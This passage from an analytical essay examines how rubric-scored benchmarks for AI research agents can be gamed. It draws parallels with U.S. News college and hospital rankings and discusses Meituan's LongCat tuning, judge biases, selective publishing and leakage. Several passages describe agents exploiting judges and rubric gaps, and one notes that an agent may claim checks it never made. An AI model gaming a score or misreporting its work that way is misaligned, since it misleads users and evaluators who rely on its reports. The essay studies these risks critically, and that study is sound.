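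Models are much better at choosing between reports than at scoring them one at a time. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two methods. Choosing directly was on average 24.8 percentage points more accurate with pairs of reports, and 28.4 points more accurate with groups of four. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 chose the right report from a pair 81% of the time, but only 52.5% of the time when it scored each report separately.

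Part of the difference comes from ties, which counted as wrong answers. The judges gave a great many reports a score of 80 or 85, so a finer scale or a detailed rubric might recover some of the lost accuracy. Comparison is also sensitive to the order of the reports, which changed accuracy by up to 7 points. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking for a verdict in both orders.

"Accuracy" here mostly means agreement with the rubric that originally scored the reports. The study therefore can't show that comparison corrects a faulty rubric, because a judge that corrected the rubric's mistake would be scored as less accurate.

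In one example, two reports discuss how to train small models. The rubric gives the most weight to explaining why distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, works better than reinforcement learning. One report scores 0.56 on the rubric and the other 0.33, but three judges without the rubric all preferred the lower-scoring report. Liu and colleagues count this as the judges' error. However, both reports missed the same three points in the rubric, and a reader who cared more about reinforcement learning might well have agreed with the judges.

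In 63.5% of the 52 failures analysed, the judge considered qualities other than those in the rubric. Judges also missed citation problems and favoured long or neatly structured reports. Dense tables and figures easily swayed them, whether or not the numbers were right. Training an agent to win comparisons would give it an incentive to add more such tables and figures.

Ratings based on comparisons are also only relative, so they don't show whether a model's work is good enough to use. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the AA-Briefcase table with 1,811 points, 15 more than Claude Opus 5.5. On the usual scale for such ratings, that lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, and the margins of error overlapped. Rubric scores are more helpful for judging whether work is usable. At the benchmark's launch, the leading model met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. AA-Briefcase uses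 a rubric to check facts and instruction-following, and comparisons to judge analysis and presentation.

### What each design leaves open

| Design | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | Effort shifting between known criteria, if the agent dislikes risk | Missing criteria, false reporting |
| Yearly revisions | Tricks that worked under the old formula | New tricks, less reason for slow investments |
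| Evolving rubrics | Gaps that show up in some of the sampled reports | Faults that every report shares, the rubric writer's tastes |
| Rubric dropout | Tricks that depend on one criterion | Missing criteria, much of the late decline in quality |
| Private test sets | Leakage, fitting an agent to particular answers | Judge errors, effort shifting, unequal access |
| Paired comparison | Some gaps in the rubric, bunched scores | The judge's tastes, order effects |

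Under all of these designs, a developer can still test twenty versions of an agent and publish only the highest score, which may be partly luck. An agent can also still claim to have made a check that it never made.

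## Whether the rankings record predicts how research agents will behave

The record of colleges and hospitals is a guide to research agents only if the two situations are alike in the ways that matter. The argument that they are alike has four premises:

1. Published scores affect the fortunes of those who receive them.
2. Developers build their agents to do well on public rubrics.
3. Raising a score often costs less than raising the quality it should track.
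4. The people who could detect this don't punish it.

Not every pattern needs all four. Selection depends heavily on people caring about published scores, because a company gains little by publishing its luckiest result if nobody looks at leaderboards. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on this, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more likely whether or not customers see the score.

### Hospital ranks and patient numbers

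The best evidence that published scores affect the institutions being scored comes from hospitals. In *Reacting to Rankings* (2008), the economist Devin Pope studied the annual U.S. News list of "America's Best Hospitals", which ranked the top 40 to 50 hospitals in each specialty. He used records of Medicare patients in California from 1998 to 2004, and in a sample of hospitals elsewhere from 1994 to 2002, to compare each hospital department with itself as its rank changed.

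Rising one place brought a department about 0.9% more non-emergency patients. Departments moved by an average of 5.5 places a year, so the rankings changed their number of non-emergency patients by about 5% a year. The average department in the study treated 120 such patients in half a year, so 5% is about six patients. Overtaking another ranked hospital in the same state had a larger effect, nearly 7%. If the sample is representative, the rankings moved more than 15,000 Medicare patients and $750 million between hospitals from 1993 to 2004.

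Pope has three reasons to doubt that patients were responding to improvements they had noticed without looking at the ranks. Emergency patients, who can rarely choose their hospital, didn't respond to the ranks. The effect came mainly after U.S. News published each list, although the data behind it were one to three years old. U.S. News also printed a percentage score beside each rank, and the rank made about the same difference when he held that score constant. People seem to have reacted to a hospital's place in the order even when little separated it from its neighbours. Pope can't tell from the study whether patients read the list themselves or followed doctors who had read it.

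Other published scores have had less effect. Pope cites one study of New York's report cards on bypass surgery in which hospitals flagged as poor lost patients but those flagged as good gained none, and another that found no change in market share.

*College Rankings as an Interorganizational Dependency* (Bastedo and Bowman, 2010) found that the U.S. News ranking significantly influenced administrators, faculty, alumni and out-of-state students, while foundations and companies that fund research largely ignored it. The ranking had its strongest effect inside higher education, although U.S. News designs it mainly for outsiders. Arizona State University's president had a $60,000 bonus in his contract for raising the university's tier, though such clauses seem to be rare.

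### Who looks at research-agent leaderboards

There appears to be no published evidence that buyers of research agents consult rubric leaderboards, or that a higher rank brings more customers. The nearest evidence concerns how companies choose AI models in general. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The survey found that companies increasingly used outside benchmarks such as Arena as a first filter, then ran their own trials. This suggests that a poor score could keep a product out of the trials, but a lead of a point or two would rarely decide the sale.

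Other surveys of business customers suggest that benchmarks matter even less. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that 65% of respondents preferred established suppliers where available, because of trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Fortune (2026) reports that buyers in another survey valued integration with their existing software more than smarter models. A company that already pays Google or Microsoft for office software may use whichever research agent comes with it.

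Researchers who use AI models don't follow the leaderboards closely either. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists, seven of whom relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations. They report that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that five of them had barely heard of leaderboards. The three who worked on language processing did feel pressure, because reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top-ranked models. As with colleges, the scores may matter more to insiders than to customers.

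ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch, cellcog-max and SPIA DeepResearch held the top three places on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard on 14 September 2026, according to a snapshot reproduced by Meituan. Few buyers are likely to know any of them. Google's and OpenAI's official entries ranked lower, although they were for older versions of the companies' products.

Some developers clearly expect a high rank to help. Dupple's *How Leni beat Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI* (2026), a promotional page, advertises that the product Leni came first on a benchmark that Perplexity built. Similarly, within about two years of U.S. News adding hospital data to its ranking formula, over 85% of hospital chief executives in a survey cited by Pope knew of the rankings and had used them in advertising.

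There is therefore strong evidence for the premise in the case of the U.S. News hospital rankings, but hardly any in the case of buyers of research agents. The premise is more plausible for engineers, researchers and investors, who may be enough to influence what a developer builds.

### How Meituan tuned its agent

There is much better evidence that developers build to public rubrics. The fullest account is Meituan's report on LongCat-DeepResearch, from September 2026, which compares the company's agent with three rivals:

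| Test | LongCat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | LongCat's lead over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 55.25 | 54.95 | 53.43 | 50.21 | +0.30 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 51.35 | 47.16 | 48.18 | 46.72 | +3.17 |
| ResearchRubrics | 79.83 | 74.21 | 72.91 | 64.92 | +5.62 |
| Meituan's in-house test | 76.04 | 76.59 | 61.42 | 42.49 | −0.55 |

Meituan's engineers compared possible designs by scoring them on parts of DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. The company acknowledges that they had already inspected these subsets and had chosen some of the tasks using earlier scores. For a study of how much editing a draft needs, they enlarged the subsets after seeing the first results. The agent had no access to the rubrics while writing, but the engineers could still have chosen designs that suited those particular tasks.

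An agent that led on every public test and lost on a separate one is what one would expect to see if its developer had tuned it to the public tests. But several details of the comparison make this weak evidence of gaming:

- A difference of 0.55 points could easily be chance, as could the 0.30-point lead on DeepResearch Bench.
- LongCat lost in-house because of presentation, where it scored 53.0 and ChatGPT's agent scored 74.6. The two tied on content, and LongCat led on analysis. Its presentation was also weaker than ChatGPT's on the public tests.
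- LongCat beat Claude's agent by 14.6 points in-house and Gemini's by 33.6, more than on any public test. Tuning to the public tests alone should have had the opposite effect, although the scales differ and Google's agent ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which comes from its faster, cheaper line of models.
- The in-house test isn't neutral. Meituan designed it, a program marks it, and the engineers may have tuned the agent to it too.

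The scores also exclude missing reports, and the number of reports scored varied between products. Most importantly, Meituan doesn't publish LongCat's in-house results from before the tuning, so nobody outside the company can apply the working test for gaming.

The report contains better evidence of effort shifting. Meituan says its system prioritises finding evidence and covering the research requirements, and that the resulting reports "can be lengthy, dense, or repetitive". The wider leaderboard shows a similar pattern. The ten submitted systems that ranked above Google's 2025 agent in the September snapshot beat it by an average of 4.8 points for insight, 3.9 for comprehensiveness and 3.8 for following instructions, but only 1.9 for readability. Because readability also improved, this is a shift in emphasis rather than gaming.

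Smaller developers and academics use the same benchmarks. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (Prateek, 2026) describes a one-person project that scored 46.21 on DeepResearch Bench, above the 45 listed for Claude's agent. The same developer's previous system scored 34.72. *DEEPRUBRIC* and *Dr.Credit*, which both train agents on rubrics, also report results on DeepResearch Bench. Using a common benchmark is good scientific practice, but it gives every developer the same target.

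### When points are cheaper than quality

The U.S. News hospital rankings are an extreme case of a score that barely tracked the quality it was meant to measure. The magazine said reputation and death rates each counted for a third of the total. Pope found that reputation explained over 95% of the variation in the final scores, because it varied so much more between hospitals than death rates did. Death rates explained less than 1%, so a department could have saved many more patients and barely moved up the list.

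Research rubrics aren't that bad, because an agent usually has to find something to earn a point. But the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues shows that training can raise a rubric score while making answers worse, at least for small models answering medical questions. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test on research agents with human readers.

The edits that Meituan examined individually show that a report's score can be only loosely connected to its quality. In one report, the editing stage corrected the size and location of a study, and the score rose by 1.6 points. In another, on a metal-shaping process called hydroforming, the judge credited several facts only after editing, though most of them were already in the draft. In a third, on universal basic income, editing made the sections clearer, so the report met a criterion for structure. But editing also made the sourcing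 vaguer, so the report no longer met a more heavily weighted criterion for citations, and its score fell.

Good presentation may also be an easy way to reach first place. By Dupple's figures, Leni beat Perplexity overall by 71.6% to 70.5%. The two were nearly equal in factual accuracy, at 66.7% and 66.5%, but Leni led by 11.5 points on presentation and 8.4 on citations. Better citations and clearer pages help readers, but a buyer would be wrong to take first place as a sign of more accurate research.

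Whether it is easier to gain points than to improve quality also depends on how much useful work an agent still has to do. LongCat scored highest of the four products on DeepResearch Bench II, at only about 51%. An agent that misses 35 of 70 criteria can gain a lot by finding the missing facts, and its engineers can start with the easiest. Once it misses only five, those criteria may require facts that are very hard to find or be impossible to interpret, and it becomes easier to persuade the judge with a confident sentence. Real improvement is probably still the easier way to gain many points, but this will change as scores rise, unless evaluators keep making the benchmarks harder.

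### Who would punish gaming

False figures have sometimes led to heavy penalties. Columbia agreed to a $9 million settlement, and Temple's former business dean received a prison sentence. But the law schools that moved scholarships toward high scorers broke no rule, and most faced no penalty beyond criticism.

The AI industry treats the two kinds of conduct in much the same way. Meta drew widespread criticism for entering a specially tuned Llama 4 on Arena. Arena later tightened its rules, but one of the computer scientists Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed still cited the episode as a reason for distrust. Meituan used public benchmarks to choose its design and caused no comparable scandal. It's hard to see why it should have, since the company disclosed the practice.

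Buyers could punish gaming by choosing another product only if they noticed it. Sierra Ventures' *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?* reports that most companies in its survey had no systematic way to evaluate AI systems, particularly for specialised work. In an informal trial, buyers will notice if an agent is slow or unreadable, but they may miss a small rise in errors. If the share of false claims doubles from 2% to 4%, a buyer who checks 50 claims can expect to find two errors instead of one, a difference they could easily attribute to chance.

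Rivals have more expertise and a stronger motive. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial products on 104 questions from users of a financial research service. Moonshot's Kimi met the most criteria, 58.6%, followed by ByteDance's Doubao at 53.5%, Gemini at 53.3% and ChatGPT at 46.7%. Perplexity's agent came last at 22.2%. According to Dupple's figures, however, Perplexity's agent scored 70.5% on the company's own benchmark and beat both Gemini and ChatGPT.

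The reversal doesn't show that Perplexity games its benchmark. The financial questions were in Chinese and often about Chinese shares, while *DRACO* (2026), Perplexity's benchmark, comes from requests by the company's own users. Several of the researchers behind the financial test also work at StepFun, which makes a competing agent, and an internal system they entered placed fourth. The two tests show that the agents' ranking depends on the questions, but not why.

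Noise makes it even harder to prove that a developer inflated its score, because the developer can usually say, plausibly, that it was lucky. When Luan and colleagues ran the same judge three times, 9% of its verdicts changed at least once. They sensibly treat near-ties, such as the 0.2 points between Doubao and Gemini, as ties. *AI Cartography* (2026) compared models' leaderboard ranks with a statistical estimate of their general ability. Only one model in the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

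The fourth premise is therefore mostly true of effort shifting and lucky scores, but much less true of false statements, which rivals can expose and which damage a company's credibility.

### Four differences between institutions and AI products

Research agents differ from colleges and hospitals in ways that help some patterns and hinder others.

| Difference | Makes these less likely | Makes these more likely, or doesn't affect them |
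|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can rerun the test | False scores, lucky scores, special test versions | Effort shifting |
| Buyers see the report | Padding, poor organisation | Missing evidence, false claims |
| Agents can change in weeks | Known faults that the developer wants to fix | Effort shifting, exploiting the judge |
| Benchmarks compete | Fitting the quirks of one rubric | Publishing only favourable results |

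Meituan could test its rivals' research agents by using them as any customer would, whereas nobody can repeat a Columbia education to check its class sizes. Running an agent again removes most of the luck from its score and exposes a developer that tested one version and sold another. It has no effect on effort shifting, because an agent that earned its points by covering everything on the rubric would earn them again. Companies also update their products and the web changes, so a lower score next month wouldn't prove that the original was false.

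Unlike a surgical patient, who is unconscious during the operation, the buyer of a research report can read all of it. One of LongCat's reports, on AI and the labour market, ran to 121,366 characters, which would take well over an hour to read. It scored only 11 out of 100 because it missed studies that the rubric required. Any customer would notice the length, but they would be less likely to notice the missing studies, since people usually commission research because they don't know what it should contain. Customers therefore press developers to fix the faults that are easiest to see, which may not be the most serious.

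Research agents can improve their scores much faster than universities can climb the rankings, and this difference should worry evaluators most. Northeastern took 17 years to climb 113 places. Meituan raised the DeepResearch Bench II score from 33.1 to 48.7 by replacing a simple research loop with its new workflow, without changing or retraining the underlying model. Developers can also correct faults quickly, and the DR Tulu method can add penalties for new tricks during training, but this helps only if someone notices the fault and wants to fix it.

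U.S. News has dominated American college rankings for decades, whereas research agents can be tested on many benchmarks. *DRACO* compares itself with 13 others, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the field as growing rapidly. An agent tuned to one rubric's peculiarities may do badly on the other benchmarks. But many of them reward coverage, so competition among them does little to correct that preference.

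Competition also makes a flattering result easier to find. Suppose five equally good agents take 14 tests, and chance alone decides who wins each. The probability that a particular agent wins at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^{14} \approx 96\%.$$

With a single test it would be 20%. A developer that still wins nothing can publish a benchmark of its own.

### Gains outside the training rubric

Defenders of rubric training can reply that training an agent against a rubric is fine if the rubric is good. Their best evidence is that DR Tulu improved on short factual questions after reinforcement learning on long reports.

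Other results are also encouraging. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, the agent trained on learned rubrics beat the other open systems on both readability and comprehensiveness, so wider coverage needn't make a report harder to read. LongCat's results also suggest that its design works beyond the tasks its engineers studied. Meituan's published design studies used only DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics, but the new workflow also raised the score on the original DeepResearch Bench from 47.7 to 53.6. Under that benchmark's formula, the agent's marks relative to the reference report's rose by roughly 27%. The score on ResearchRubrics rose by 19%.

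These gains are harder to interpret than DR Tulu's, because model judges score all three benchmarks and could share the same biases. DR Tulu's gain on short questions was only about three points. Still, the evidence is enough to reject the idea that higher rubric scores are mostly illusory. It also fits much of the institutional record, in which colleges built residence halls and nursing homes hired nurses partly because a formula rewarded doing so.

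### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The forecasts below are inferences from this evidence and do not appear in the works cited. The percentages are judgments, not the output of a model.

Leading research agents will very probably (90%) write better reports in 2028 than in 2026, because the underlying models are improving. This forecast would be wrong if experts who compared reports on new questions, without knowing which year each came from, didn't prefer the 2028 ones. The other forecasts are about how much scores will reflect that improvement.

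| Pattern | Direction | Confidence | What would show the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort shifting | More: coverage improves faster than readability | 80% | One judge scores agents from both years and finds equal gains |
| Exploiting the judge | Less | 65% | Experts reject a larger share of the points judges award than in 2026 |
| Exploiting gaps in the rubric | More | 75% | In long training runs of research agents, blind expert ratings rise for as long as the rubric score does |
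| Selection | More | 85% | Most developers launching agents in 2028 disclose how many versions and runs they tested |
| False scores from large developers | Still rare | 75% | Reruns or admissions establish two or more cases |
| Unsupported citations | Fewer | 70% | Google's and OpenAI's agents still have about one in five |
| Leakage | More on public tests, but usually worth under five points | 70% | Reruns with leaked pages blocked find fewer affected runs, or typically lower scores by more than five points |

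Confidence in effort shifting is high because it requires no dishonesty and has probably already begun. A popular benchmark that limited report length, or measured how quickly readers could use the reports, might reverse the trend.

The forecasts for judges and rubrics are opposite because better models make better judges but, as in the medical experiment, don't supply missing criteria. The forecast for judges is less certain because stronger agents may also make mistakes that are harder to catch.

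Developers can select their best results with almost no effort, and no authority requires them to publish their failures. A benchmark can discourage this practice, as Arena does with its rule for developers that test more than ten versions, but a developer that dislikes the rules can advertise its results on another benchmark.

False scores should stay rarer than in college rankings because rivals can buy the product and test it. This check works less well on small developers whose agents aren't publicly available. Unsupported citations should become less common because customers and programs can open the links. An agent's false claim that it checked a figure is harder to catch without its logs, and such claims have at most an even chance of becoming less common.

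Leakage will probably spread because the public benchmarks' tasks and criteria remain online, where agents can find them and developers may collect them as training data. The effect on most scores will probably be small, since blocking leaked pages lowered agents' scores by about five points at most in tests by Pang and colleagues. Those tests used short factual questions, however, and a leaked rubric for a long report could have a larger effect.
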